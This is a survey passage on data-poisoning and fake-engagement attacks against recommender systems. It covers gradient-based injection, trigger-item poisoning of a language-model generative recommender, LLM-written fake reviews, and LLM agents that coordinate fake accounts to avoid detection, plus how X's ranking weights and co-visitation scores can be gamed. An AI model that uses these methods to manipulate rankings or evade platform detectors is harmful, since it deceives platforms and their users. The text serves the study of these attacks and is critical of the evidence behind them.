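Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, argued that earlier attacks had all used an incomplete gradient. The full derivative has two parts:

$$\frac{dG}{d\tilde R}=\frac{\partial G}{\partial\tilde R}+\frac{\partial G}{\partial\theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\tilde R}$$

The first part covers any direct use of the fake data in computing predictions, with the trained parameters held constant. The second covers how training changes those parameters. According to Tang and colleagues, all four earlier attacks they examined, including Li and colleagues', left out the second part. In the matrix factorization example above, this omission meant holding the user vectors fixed, which left 0.20 points out of Carl's prediction.

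Unrolled training recovers the second part. Training is a sequence of steps $\theta_{l+1}=\theta_l-\eta\nabla L(\theta_l)$, and the fake data enter the loss at each one. Differentiating a step gives

$$\frac{d\theta_{l+1}}{d\tilde R}=\left(I-\eta H_l\right)\frac{d\theta_l}{d\tilde R}-\eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\tilde R}\nabla L(\theta_l)$$

where $H_l$ contains the second derivatives of the loss at step $l$. The first term carries forward the effect of the fake data on earlier steps, and the last adds their effect on this one. Software can apply the rule backward through the whole run, but it must store the parameters from every step. For a large model this takes too much memory, so an attacker may unroll only the last few steps.

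Tang and colleagues measured how much that shortcut weakens the attack, using artificial data with 900 genuine users, 100 fake ones and 300 items. The target's hit ratio at 10 was 56.8 percent when they unrolled all 100 training steps and 36.8 percent when they unrolled only the last five. There were 11 percent as many fake users as genuine ones, far more than in most experiments.

Tang and colleagues then used real check-ins from the location service Gowalla, with 131 fake accounts, an attack size of 1 percent. For matrix factorization, an attack that unrolled a tenth of the training steps usually did much better than one using the older gradient. The result held only partly for an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each item's column of the interaction matrix and then reconstructs it. On the artificial data, unrolling many steps strengthened the attack on the autoencoder, but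 the exact gradient did not produce the strongest attack. On Gowalla, unrolling mostly brought no gain. Tang and colleagues suspect that a slightly wrong gradient can help the search escape a poor solution. Their case that earlier work understated the threat is therefore strongest for matrix factorization.

They also reported that unpopular items were harder to promote. Each target was a set of five venues, and the hit ratio was the share of users who had at least one of them in their top 50. The attack raised this ratio from 10.1 to 14.1 percent for venues in the top 5 percent by check-ins, and from 0.05 to 1.8 percent for venues in the bottom half. It added more users for the popular venues but multiplied the audience of the unpopular ones by 37, which may be worth more to the owner of a new café.

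### Random-walk recommenders

Some recommenders rank items by a random walk on the graph that links users to the items they rated. The walk starts at the user and moves along links with probabilities proportional to the ratings. At each step, it may instead jump back to the start, with probability $\alpha$. The long-run share of time the walk spends at each point, $p_u$, satisfies

$$p_u=(1-\alpha)\,Q\,p_u+\alpha\,e_u$$

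where $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving between points and $e_u$ is 1 at the user and 0 elsewhere. The items with the largest shares become the recommendations.

A fake profile connects its filler items to the target. If it rates the target 5 and ten fillers 4 each, a random walk that reaches the profile moves on to the target with probability $5/45$, or 11 percent. More fillers would bring more walks to the profile but send a smaller share of them to the target. Popular fillers are close to many users, but each has so many raters that the walk seldom moves from it to the fake profile.

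Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, computed the best fillers by differentiating the equation for $p_u$ with respect to a fake rating $\tilde r$:

$$\frac{\partial p_u}{\partial\tilde r}=(1-\alpha)\frac{\partial Q}{\partial\tilde r}\,p_u+(1-\alpha)\,Q\,\frac{\partial p_u}{\partial\tilde r}$$

This is a linear system, which the attacker solves by repeated substitution. Tang and colleagues list the attack among those that use an incomplete gradient, but a random-walk recommender has no trained parameters, so the gradient has no second part to leave out.

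The table shows hit ratios at 10 for random targets with an attack size of 1 percent. The two lower rows come from Fang and colleagues' 2020 experiments, in which they reran the 2018 attack for comparison.

| Dataset | Ratings per item | No attack | Average profiles | Optimized profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 59 | 0.22% | 0.30% | 0.69% |
| Amazon Instant Video | 4.5 | 0.19% | 3.97% | 6.25% |
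| Amazon Digital Music | 5.7 | 0.21% | not tested | 20.7% |
| Yelp | 20 | 0.23% | not tested | 26.6% |

One method's hit ratio varies almost fortyfold between datasets, far more than the hit ratios of optimized and average profiles differ on any single dataset. Fang and colleagues suspected that sparse data make it easier for a fake profile to resemble many users at once. Sparsity can't be the whole explanation, since Yelp has more ratings per item than Amazon's videos. The comparison with average profiles slightly disadvantages template attacks, because each fake user rated only ten filler items. For items with at most five ratings, the optimized attack raised the hit ratio on Amazon Instant Video from 0.01 to 5.8 percent, the 580-fold increase that the paper highlights.

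### Deep recommenders

Unrolling also works in principle for neural recommenders, but Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) judged it impractical to retrain a large network thousands of times for each fake user. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, they instead ask which profile would fit a recommender that the attack had already compromised.

For each fake user, the attacker adds an account that rates only the target and trains a copy of the recommender on the resulting data. The attacker then trains the copy further, adding a loss term that favors placing the target on every user's recommendation list. Next, the attacker uses the copy to predict which other items the fake user would like and takes the top predictions as fillers. Each time an item is used as a filler, the attacker reduces its chance of being picked again, which links the target to a wider range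 of items.

The attacked system was NeuMF, which combines matrix factorization with a multilayer network. On MovieLens 1M, which has 6,040 users and about 270 ratings per film, an attack size of 5 percent (about 300 fake accounts) gave randomly chosen target films a hit ratio of 0.99 percent. At that ratio, a target appears on the lists of about 60 genuine users. The hit ratio was about 1.2 times that of the best competing attack. The method did better in relative terms on a small Last.fm dataset of 701 users, where it multiplied the audience of unpopular artists by about 53.

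### Contrastive recommenders and the spread of vectors

Training with a pairwise ranking loss pulls each user's vector toward items the user chose and away from items the user did not. Popular items are the chosen ones more often, so their vectors gather near the users', and unpopular items end up far from both. Many recent graph recommenders add a contrastive loss that counteracts this. Training makes two slightly altered versions, $z'_p$ and $z''_p$, of the vector of each user or item $p$, for instance by deleting some links from the graph. It scales them to length one and minimizes

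$$-\sum_p\ln\frac{\exp(z_p'^{\top}z_p''/\tau)}{\sum_n\exp(z_p'^{\top}z_n''/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. The numerator draws the two versions of the same user or item together. The denominator pushes different users and items apart, which spreads the vectors more evenly through the space.

The even spread helps legitimate unpopular items reach users. It also helps attackers, because the item they promote is usually unpopular. That item starts out closer to many users, so it has to move less to enter their recommendation lists. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023) saw this effect even with random profiles in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks*. On data from the review site Epinions, random profiles gave the target a hit ratio at 50 of 0.42 percent on LightGCN, a graph recommender without the contrastive loss, and between 0.82 and 1.61 percent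 on four contrastive models. The overall accuracy of the contrastive models remained stable.

Their own attack, CLeaR, deliberately increases the spread of the vectors. It measures this spread by the singular values of the matrix of all vectors, which show how far the vectors extend in each direction. If a few values are much larger than the rest, the vectors lie mostly along a few directions. CLeaR alternates between training the model and adjusting the fake profiles to even out the singular values and raise the target's score above that of the last item on each user's list. The table gives hit ratios at 50 on Epinions with an attack size of 1 percent, where the target had almost no hits before the attack.

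| Recommender | Random profiles | Best of eight other attacks | CLeaR, spread only | CLeaR, rank only | CLeaR, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL4Rec | 0.82% | 5.12% | 1.58% | 3.59% | 5.56% |
| SGL | 1.51% | 2.89% | 1.68% | 2.19% | 4.15% |
| SimGCL | 1.17% | 3.11% | 0.94% | 3.03% | 3.42% |
| XSimGCL | 1.61% | 4.58% | 2.45% | 3.01% | 4.70% |

Increasing the spread alone accomplishes little, and on SimGCL it does worse than random profiles. Combining it with the rank goal works better than the rank goal alone in all four models, which is the best evidence for the explanation. The mathematical argument is weaker. Wang, Yin and colleagues prove that more even singular values lower an upper bound on the contrastive loss, then treat lowering the bound as equivalent to lowering the loss, although the loss can stay the same when the bound falls. CLeaR's lead over the best competing attack is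 also small on two of the models, and its hit ratio on MovieLens 1M never exceeded 0.84 percent.

### Generative recommenders

A generative recommender assigns each item a short sequence of code symbols derived from the item's features. A language model then uses the user's history to predict the next item's code one symbol at a time, rather than scoring a list of candidates. Large short-video platforms already use such systems. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) attacks one without access to its parameters or training data. The attacker sees only the catalog and the recommendations returned for histories it submits.

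Each fake history ends with a popular item, called the trigger, followed by the target, so the model learns that the target comes after the trigger. When fake histories made up 1 percent of the training data, the target's hit ratio at 10 among test users whose latest item was the trigger rose by 43.3 percentage points for Amazon's industrial products, 33.5 for office products and 9.8 for short videos. Fake histories that put the target after random items raised it by 0.1, 0.0 and 1.3 points. The test favors this attack because it includes only users who had just interacted with the trigger, but it shows that an attacker can use a small share of fake histories to promote a target to the audience of one popular product.

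In the full method, the attacker also chooses the items that precede the trigger, looking for short histories $Q$ after which the system already ranks the trigger highly and whose items often appear in the system's recommendations. The attacker combines these two signals into a score $U(Q)$ and uses each history with probability proportional to $e^{U(Q)/a}$, where a larger $a$ spreads the fake histories more widely. This formula solves the optimization directly, so the attacker does not need to differentiate through training. Choosing histories this way improved on competing attacks by up to 16.3 percentage points.

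### Attackers with less data

The other attacks assume that the attacker has the training data. Huang and colleagues point out that ratings on Amazon and Yelp are public, so anyone can collect them with a crawler. That assumption is less realistic for clicks, views and purchases, which usually only the platform can see.

Attacks weaken only somewhat when the attacker sees just part of the data. When Huang and colleagues gave the attacker only 30 percent of the MovieLens 1M ratings, the hit ratio fell from 0.99 percent to 0.92 percent, still at least 1.3 times that of the competing attacks. In Fang and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the attack weakened as the visible share shrank but still outperformed Li and colleagues' method. It also worked almost as well when the attacker guessed the wrong length for the recommender's vectors. However, the visible ratings in those experiments were the ones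 closest to the target in the graph of users and items, which favored the attacker.

An attacker who has no ratings can use template profiles instead, which are only slightly less effective on sparse data. On Amazon Instant Video, with an attack size of 5 percent, Fang and colleagues' optimized profiles reached a hit ratio of 29.7 percent, while random profiles, which require only the site's overall rating distribution, reached 26.9 percent.

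## Attacks that work without access to the model

Researchers have designed attacks for outsiders who can see what a platform recommends but don't know its algorithm or data. Many black-box attacks also need some data from genuine users.

### Surrogates built from public recommendations

An attacker without ratings data can collect recommendation lists instead. A product page on a shopping site often shows other products that customers viewed, and MovieLens suggests films to a new account after it has rated a few. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse Attack*, trained a surrogate on such lists. The surrogate gives every item a vector and places items close together if the site recommends one alongside the other. In the simplest version, training minimizes

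$$\sum_{(i,j)}\sum_{k}\max\left(0,\;m+\|v_i-v_j\|^2-\|v_i-v_k\|^2\right)$$

where the page for item $i$ lists item $j$ but not item $k$, each $v$ is an item's vector, and $m$ is a margin. If $m$ is 1 and the squared distances from $i$ are 2 to the listed item and 2.5 to the unlisted one, the loss is 0.5. Training then moves the vectors until the gap reaches 1. The full version adds a term for the angle between vectors and takes account of list positions and ratings. Its item similarities had correlations of 0.48 to 0.68 with those of five recommenders trained on MovieLens 1M. With the distance term alone, the correlation fell as low as 0.19.

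Zhang and colleagues also sampled live sites. For Airbnb listings in Manhattan, the surrogate reproduced 97 percent of the site's top-ten recommendations. For Amazon as a whole, it reproduced 74 percent of the top ten and 50 percent of the top twenty. The sample of 50,000 products covered 0.014 percent of Amazon's catalog, and the test items came from that sample, so the figures don't show how well the surrogate would reproduce recommendations for the rest of the catalog.

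*Reverse Attack* computes how the item vectors would have to move to bring a set of target items close to many other items, then converts those movements into pairs of items for fake users to click or rate together. For ethical reasons, the researchers attacked only stored datasets. They measured success as the share of top-ten places that went to the target items, which is not comparable with the hit ratios in other studies. With an attack size of 5 percent on MovieLens 100K and a matrix factorization model trained with the pairwise loss, the targets took 29.8 percent of the places, compared with 13.8 percent for bandwagon profiles and 36.5 percent for Li and colleagues' stronger method, which had access to the data and the algorithm. The paper's introduction describes its attack as better than white-box methods, but the attack did slightly worse than Li and colleagues' method in most of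 the matrix factorization tests.

The poor coverage of Amazon may matter less to an attacker who only wants to promote a product within its category. About three quarters of Amazon's subcategories contain fewer than 10,000 items. In the blues section of an Amazon music dataset, which has 6,772 users, 100 fake accounts put their target items in 42.9 percent of the top-ten places.

### IndirectAD and the trigger item

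An attacker who has some of the interaction data can train a surrogate model on it. Huang and colleagues found that their attack on neural recommenders still worked when they did not know the network's architecture. *IndirectAD* attributes such transfer between models to the data, since different models learn from the same patterns of which items occur together.

Like AlignPoison, IndirectAD links the target to a trigger, in this case an item that is easier to promote. For example, someone promoting an obscure history book to thriller readers might choose a thriller as the trigger. The fake profiles promote the thriller and also contain the history book, so the recommender learns to suggest both to the same people. To find a trigger, the attacker runs one optimization step on the surrogate for each candidate and picks the item whose loss falls most. The attacker then optimizes the profiles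 for both items at once, weighted equally.

The experiments used datasets of Amazon books, Amazon art supplies, Steam games, and MovieLens 1M. The surrogate was WRMF, a form of matrix factorization for clicks, and the attacked models were WRMF and two autoencoders, ItemAE and Mult-VAE. The only competing attack tested was the one by Tang and colleagues. The table gives hit ratios at 20 on WRMF with an attack size of 0.05 percent.

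| Dataset | Users | Fake accounts | No attack | Tang and colleagues | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Books | 21,965 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.38% |
| Amazon Arts | 19,008 | 4 | 0.013% | 0.013% | 0.029% |
| Steam | 31,971 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 1 | 5.82% | 5.36% | 6.20% |

The attack size is relative to the half of the users whose data the attacker has, so the five fake accounts on Amazon Books are only 0.02 percent of all users. The gains are also tiny in absolute terms. The hit ratios on Books are all multiples of 0.0952 percent, or one user in 1,050, so 0.38 percent probably means four users. On MovieLens, the unattacked hit ratio was 5.36 percent in one set of runs and 5.82 percent in another, a larger difference than the apparent effect of the single fake account.

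The Books figure applies to a group of readers with similar tastes. For a random third of users, IndirectAD's hit ratio on WRMF was 0.012 percent. A later experiment in the same study, also with random users, used an attack size of 0.05 percent and gave hit ratios of 0.19 percent for IndirectAD and 0.15 percent for Tang and colleagues' attack, a difference within the margin of error. At an attack size of 0.1 percent, the difference was clearer, with 0.74 percent for IndirectAD and 0.31 percent for the other attack. The evidence for a useful effect is therefore stronger at the larger attack size.

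IndirectAD also appeared to evade an existing detector, whose AUC was never above 0.22. The AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random fake profile as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At 0.22, the detector usually rated the genuine profile as more suspicious, so reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.78. A simpler detector, which looked for unusual pairs of items, reached 0.72 when every fake profile contained both the trigger and the target.

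### Profiles from adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network trains two neural networks against each other. The generator $G$ produces fake examples, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an example is real:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb E\left[\ln D(x)\right]+\mathbb E\left[\ln\left(1-D(z)\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a genuine profile and $z$ is one that the generator $G$ made. As the discriminator gets better at telling them apart, the generator must make better imitations.

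*Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adapted this method in an attack called AUSH, which builds each fake profile from a genuine user's. In the MovieLens 100K experiments, AUSH copied 90 of that user's ratings as fillers, and the generator supplied ratings for three popular films from the target film's genre. One extra loss term keeps the generated ratings close to the genuine user's tastes, and another pushes them toward the maximum to strengthen the effect on users who like those three films.

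Lin and colleagues added 50 fake profiles, an attack size of about 5 percent on MovieLens 100K. Against one form of matrix factorization, AUSH gave random targets a hit ratio at 10 of 18.5 percent, barely more than the 17.9 percent for average profiles. Its lead was larger against a neural version, at 17.0 percent compared with 11.1 percent. Against the first model, random profiles beat AUSH on film ratings from FilmTrust, and segment profiles did twice as well as AUSH on Amazon car products. A standard adversarial network without AUSH's extra terms gave the target no hits on MovieLens 100K with the first model, so realistic profiles alone are not enough to promote an item.

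AUSH works without knowledge of the recommender's algorithm but requires other people's complete profiles. Zhang and colleagues object that these are hard to obtain and that using them raises privacy concerns. AUSH also doesn't check whether its fake profiles work, since none of its loss terms measures the target item's position in anyone's recommendations.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses that feedback. A program tries a sequence of actions, receives a reward, and makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. PoisonRec, a 2020 attack by Song and colleagues, uses this method to choose fake clicks. The state is what the fake accounts have done so far, the action is the next item to click, and the reward depends on how often the site then recommends the target item.

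A standard update for such a program is

$$\nabla J=\mathbb E\left[(R-b)\sum_t\nabla\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability of choosing item $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $R$ is the reward, and $b$ is the average reward so far. Suppose one set of fake profiles puts the target on 30 lists and another puts it on 10. The average is 20, so the update makes the first set's choices more likely and the second set's less likely. The formula contains nothing about the recommender's parameters, which is why the method works on a black box.

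The drawback is that each trial provides little information. If 50 accounts click 20 items each, the method has to learn about 1,000 choices from a single reward. *Towards Robust Recommendation* lists inefficient use of data and unstable learning among the method's main problems. The trials can also be slow. On a site that retrains every night, 1,000 trials would take almost three years, and each would leave fake accounts for the operator to find. Zhang and colleagues add that PoisonRec needs to know how often the site recommended certain items over a given period, which outsiders can rarely find out.

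LOKI, the attack in *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020), trains on a simulated recommender instead of experimenting on the live site. An influence approximation reduces the computation each trial needs, but the attack's success depends on how closely the simulator resembles the real system. The paper lists the size of real datasets, training time and restricted access as practical obstacles.

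CopyAttack, from 2021, narrows the search for effective fake profiles by copying genuine ones from another site. It uses spy accounts to check whether the copies have changed the recommendations. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attack requires the two sites to have overlapping user profiles, which an attacker cannot guarantee.

### Fake reviews as training data

The recommender DeepCoNN represents each user by the reviews they have written and each item by the reviews it has received, so fake reviews can directly change its recommendations. Chiang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2, an early language model, to write reviews that shift predicted ratings, but their method needs regular feedback from the recommender.

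RAGAN, the attack in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, extends AUSH's approach to include review text. One network adapts the ratings of genuine users, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writes a matching review for each rating, using genuine reviews of similar products as examples. A surrogate model that takes reviews as input estimates how well the fake profiles promote the target, and a discriminator scores how genuine they look. The attacker needs part of the site's ratings and reviews, plus public product descriptions and images.

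On Amazon reviews of musical instruments, DeepCoNN recommended the target product to nobody before the attack. With 43 fake accounts, an attack size of 3 percent, RAGAN raised the hit ratio at 10 to 56.2 percent. R-Trojan, an earlier attack that used reviews generated by GPT-2, reached 39.9 percent. With about seven accounts, RAGAN still reached 33.2 percent and R-Trojan 12.2 percent. The dataset has only 1,429 users and about 11 reviews per product, so a few dozen fake reviews can easily outnumber a product's genuine ones.

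RAGAN also beat ten other attacks on three recommenders that use only ratings. The quality of its writing can help against those models only through the surrogate, whose feedback shapes the fake ratings. On WRMF, RAGAN's hit ratio was 63.1 percent. It fell to 57.8 percent with half the data, to 55.8 percent without the example reviews, and to 46.7 percent when RAGAN was optimized only for realism, without the surrogate's feedback.

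The evidence that RAGAN is hard to detect is weaker. The study measured perplexity, which is low when a language model can predict a text well, but fluent text from any good language model will have low perplexity. The study also plotted fake profiles among genuine ones, using representations from RAGAN's own discriminator. It did not test the profiles against an independent detector, on the grounds that existing detectors were designed for ratings alone.

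### Fake users run by language models

Language models can also decide what fake accounts do. AgentSA, by Gu and colleagues, assigns each account an agent that rewrites the account's profile until it passes a check. AgentAttack, by Li and colleagues in 2026, uses a language model to select from a library of profiles made with older methods, including AUSH, and retrains a surrogate model to discard weak combinations. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* criticizes AgentSA for repeating patterns across accounts that share a prompt, and AgentAttack for being limited to its library.

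The same paper proposes AGAS, in which one agent, the Coordinator, directs the group of fake accounts over several rounds. In each round, an account may test how the recommender responds, build an ordinary-looking history, promote the target or stay inactive. The Coordinator tracks the target's rank, how similar the accounts are to one another, and any signs that the platform is ignoring their actions. It can change the accounts' roles, slow the campaign or pause accounts that look suspicious. Against graph recommenders, the group promotes the target through items that connect it to likely users, much as IndirectAD uses its trigger.

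On MovieLens 100K, with matrix factorization trained on the pairwise loss, AGAS raised the target's hit ratio at 10 from 0.18 percent to 4.0 percent. AgentAttack, the better of the two earlier agent systems, reached 1.36 percent, about the same as PoisonRec, an older reinforcement-learning attack, at 1.34 percent. AGAS had a similar lead on Netflix ratings, reaching 1.8 percent compared with 0.63 percent for AgentSA.

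The size of that lead is doubtful. Another experiment compared the three agent systems using the same language model for each. With Claude Opus 4.5, AGAS reached 4.15 percent and AgentAttack 3.52 percent, a lead of less than a fifth rather than almost threefold. Even with Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, AgentAttack did better in this experiment than in the main comparison. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Its improvement percentages also don't match the hit ratios in the same table.

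The detection results also raise questions. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged accounts that are fake) and recall (the share of fake accounts that are flagged). On MovieLens 100K, one detector's F1 was about 0.9 for PoisonRec, AgentSA and AgentAttack but only 0.35 for AGAS. Its accuracy against AGAS was 0.385, and none of the five detectors exceeded 0.40 accuracy against AGAS on any dataset. Reversing all of the first detector's verdicts would raise its accuracy to 61.5 percent, and calling every account genuine would be more accurate still if fewer than 38 percent were fake.

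By the standard definitions, that detector's accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 48 percent of the profiles in the AGAS test were fake, compared with 34 to 36 percent in the tests of the other three attacks. The attacks therefore seem to have been tested on different mixes of real and fake accounts, although the paper describes a common protocol. All these shares are far above the 0.5 to 3 percent the paper uses when it varies the number of fake users. AGAS may well be harder to detect, but these figures don't show how much harder.

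The paper calls the setting black-box, but the algorithm takes the clean interaction matrix as input and uses genuine users' histories to find the connecting items for graph recommenders. An attacker on a site that keeps click data private would not have this data.

AGAS also depends on quick feedback. During an attack, the Coordinator sees the target's rank only in the lists shown to its own accounts. The researchers then train the recommenders from scratch on the clean and poisoned data and measure the result on genuine users who played no part in the attack. This keeps the test users' data from the attacker, but the whole experiment runs offline. The paper reports that AGAS gets the target into the top ten in about 24 minutes, with a budget of 18 rounds. On a platform that retrains nightly, the Coordinator would wait a day to see each round's effect, so the same campaign could take more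 than two weeks.

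## Fake clicks, views and votes on live ranking systems

Social media feeds, shopping sites and leaderboards rank content partly by how people respond to it. Attackers can manipulate these rankings with fake engagement, such as views, clicks, likes, votes or follows from accounts they control or hire. The effect depends on where the ranking formula uses those actions, and most companies keep their formulas secret. X, formerly Twitter, has published parts of its ranking code, first in 2023 and then in several releases during 2026.

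### How X scores a post

X's model predicts how likely a particular viewer is to take each of several actions on a post, such as liking or reporting it. The feed then multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$S(u,p)=\sum_a w_a\,P_a(u,p)$$

Here $P_a(u,p)$ is the predicted probability that viewer $u$ takes action $a$ on post $p$, and $w_a$ is the weight of that action. Arvind Narayanan noted in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that no major social media platform had published its engagement formula before. The table compares the 2023 weights listed by the explainer site *Engagement Weight Calculator* with those Social Media Today reported from the August 2026 release.

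| Predicted action | March 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author responds to | 75 | not listed |
| Follow the author | not listed | 4 |
| Copy the post's link | not listed | 20 |
| Tap "not interested" | −74, combined with mute | −43 |
| Mute the author | combined with the above | −59 |
| Block the author | not listed | −31 |
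| Report the post | −369 | −234 |

The large weights mostly belong to rare actions. Twitter said in 2023 that it had originally set the weights so that each action contributed about equally to the average score, then adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics.

The weights in X's ranking formula multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past likes or reports, as JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026) explains. *Engagement Weight Calculator* misreads the weights when it divides 369 by 0.5 and concludes that a tweet would need 738 likes to overcome one report. After the August 2026 release, people made the same mistake with the new weights and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. X has added a long comment to the code to correct this misreading.

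Suppose the model gives a viewer a 10 percent chance of liking a post, 1 percent of replying, 0.2 percent of copying the link, 0.1 percent of tapping "not interested" and 0.01 percent of reporting it. With the August weights, the score is

$$0.05+0.05+0.04-0.043-0.0234=0.0736$$

If the predicted chance of a report rises to 0.05 percent, the last term becomes −0.117 and the score falls to −0.02. The predicted chance of a like would have to rise by almost 19 percentage points to offset this drop. Coordinated reports could therefore lower the score a lot if they changed the model's prediction even slightly. Raising the predicted chance of a like from 10 to 14 percent adds 0.02 to the score, and so does raising that of a copied link from 0.2 to 0.3 percent.

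X then adjusts the sum. According to JOPR, it squeezes negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, below every other post. It also lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author and cuts the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 25%. A post's reach therefore doesn't change in proportion to its score. Narayanan made this point about paying subscribers, whose scores Twitter multiplied by two to four in 2023. Their reach could have grown by less or more than that, depending on the viewer and the tweet.

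### How coordinated accounts could change a score

Fake actions can reach the formula through the model's inputs. X's description of its May 2026 code lists engagement counts among the data the system attaches to each candidate post. *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, from the newsletter codepointer, gives the example of a post that has 100 likes when one user sees it and 500 when another does. The model receives different inputs for the two users and may make different predictions. If it has learned that people tend to like posts with many likes, fake likes could raise the predicted probability that a genuine viewer will like the post.

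Fake likes could also help a post get its first audience. The August code sometimes lifts a post by a small account to around fifteenth place in a stranger's feed, to find out whether people like it. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, a commentator who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reported in late 2026 that early likes influence which new post X tries this way. Passing low thresholds of likes also gives a post other ways to reach strangers. A few fake likes may therefore matter more on a new post than on one that already has thousands.

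Fake actions also have slower effects. They become training data when X updates its model, and reports can prompt moderators or automated filters to restrict a post. JOPR therefore warns that the formula alone can't show that coordinated reporting is harmless. X applies stricter visibility rules to posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, so a restricted post may stay visible to the author's followers but disappear from other users' recommendations.

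NVD's *CVE-2023-29218*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, states that groups of Twitter accounts could lower another account's reputation score by coordinating to unfollow, mute, block and report it, and that attackers did so in March and April 2023. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, includes Twitter's reply that the effect of such actions on ranking was a deliberate design decision, not a security flaw. The two positions are compatible, because a platform that lets users' complaints affect ranking also gives some influence to people who complain in bad faith.

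X has countermeasures in the same code. Onyx Digital's *Demoted, but not labelled* describes a component that decides whether a reply is coordinated spam and can limit its reach. Mick reported that X now labels posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description, predicted replies don't count toward the ranking of a post labelled as fishing for replies, but the public code is missing a switch needed to confirm that this rule is active.

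X also changes the weights often. According to Mick, the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in the latest release, and the weight for a like rose to 0.708. Anyone who plans a campaign around published weights may be using outdated ones.

It is still hard to measure how many fake likes or reports it takes to change a post's ranking. In January 2026, X released code without the weights, and Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that researchers found it of little use for understanding the platform. The August release included the weights. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes TechCrunch's report that Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said outsiders could run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker. A researcher could then change a post's like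 count and see how its score responds, but this would leave out the effects of retraining, moderation, and real people reacting to the post.

### Items viewed together

A shopping site's "customers also viewed" list uses a simpler signal, co-visitation, which is the number of times people visit two items in the same session. In 2010, YouTube engineers described a version that scores a related video $j$ for someone watching video $i$ as

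$$s_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}}{c_i\,c_j}$$

where $c_{i,j}$ is the number of sessions that include both videos, and $c_i$ and $c_j$ are their total views. Dividing by $c_j$ stops the most popular videos from appearing beside everything.

Dividing by view counts also makes unpopular videos easy to promote. Suppose the last video on a list has 1,000 views, 40 of them in sessions with video $i$. Since $c_i$ is the same for every candidate, only the ratio $40/1{,}000=0.04$ matters. If a target video has 20 views and no such sessions, one fake co-visit raises its ratio to $1/21$, or about 0.048, which is enough to overtake the last video. If the site ranked by raw counts, the target would need 41 fake co-visits. A site can reduce the problem by ignoring pairs with few co-visits, but this also delays recommendations for new items.

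Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, worked out how an attacker should divide a limited number of fake visits among pages. They treated this as a linear optimization problem, weighing the audience each page would bring against the fake visits needed to get onto its recommendation list. For example, a page with 3,000 visitors that takes five fake co-visits is a better target than one with 10,000 visitors that takes 50. The attacker can demote an item in a similar way, by adding fake co-visits between other items until they push it off the lists.

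They tested the attack on synthetic data and on the live recommendations of YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, and found that fake visits could change what the real sites recommended. Most of the attacks in the preceding sections, by contrast, were tested only on stored data. Fang and colleagues, who published their random-walk attack a year later, distinguish it from earlier attacks on association-rule systems, which recommend items that occur together. The live tests show that those sites were vulnerable in 2017, but not how well the same fake visits would work against today's recommenders, which combine many more signals.

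### Fake engagement that draws genuine engagement

An attacker gains much more if real people respond to the promoted item. Suppose every like, fake or genuine, leads to an average of $r$ further genuine likes, because the post reaches more people or looks more popular. If $r$ is below 1, then $N$ fake likes eventually produce

$$N(r+r^2+r^3+\cdots)=\frac{Nr}{1-r}$$

genuine ones. A hundred fake likes bring in 25 genuine likes if $r$ is 0.2 and 400 if $r$ is 0.8. Fake engagement therefore works best for content that already appeals to people, and does little for content that viewers scroll past.

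Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) measured part of this effect in *Social Influence Bias*. Over five months, they randomly gave 101,281 new comments on a social news site one positive vote, one negative vote or no vote. An added positive vote made the first person to see the comment 32 percent more likely to vote it up, and raised its final rating by 25 percent on average. An added negative vote also attracted more negative votes, but other users corrected it by voting the comment up, so its final rating was not reliably lower.

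The site did not sort comments by rating, so the positive effect came from people seeing the score, not from a better position on the page. Positive votes attracted more votes on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics or general news.

Glenski and Weninger got different results on Reddit, where votes affect the order of posts and comments. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2017), one random positive vote raised the final score of posts by 11 percent on average but had no such effect on comments. A negative vote lowered the final score of posts by 5 percent and of comments by 37 percent. The results may differ because an early negative vote on Reddit moves a comment down the page, where fewer people see it and can correct the score. The experiments show that a single early vote can have lasting effects, but their results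 conflict on whether attackers can rely on negative votes.

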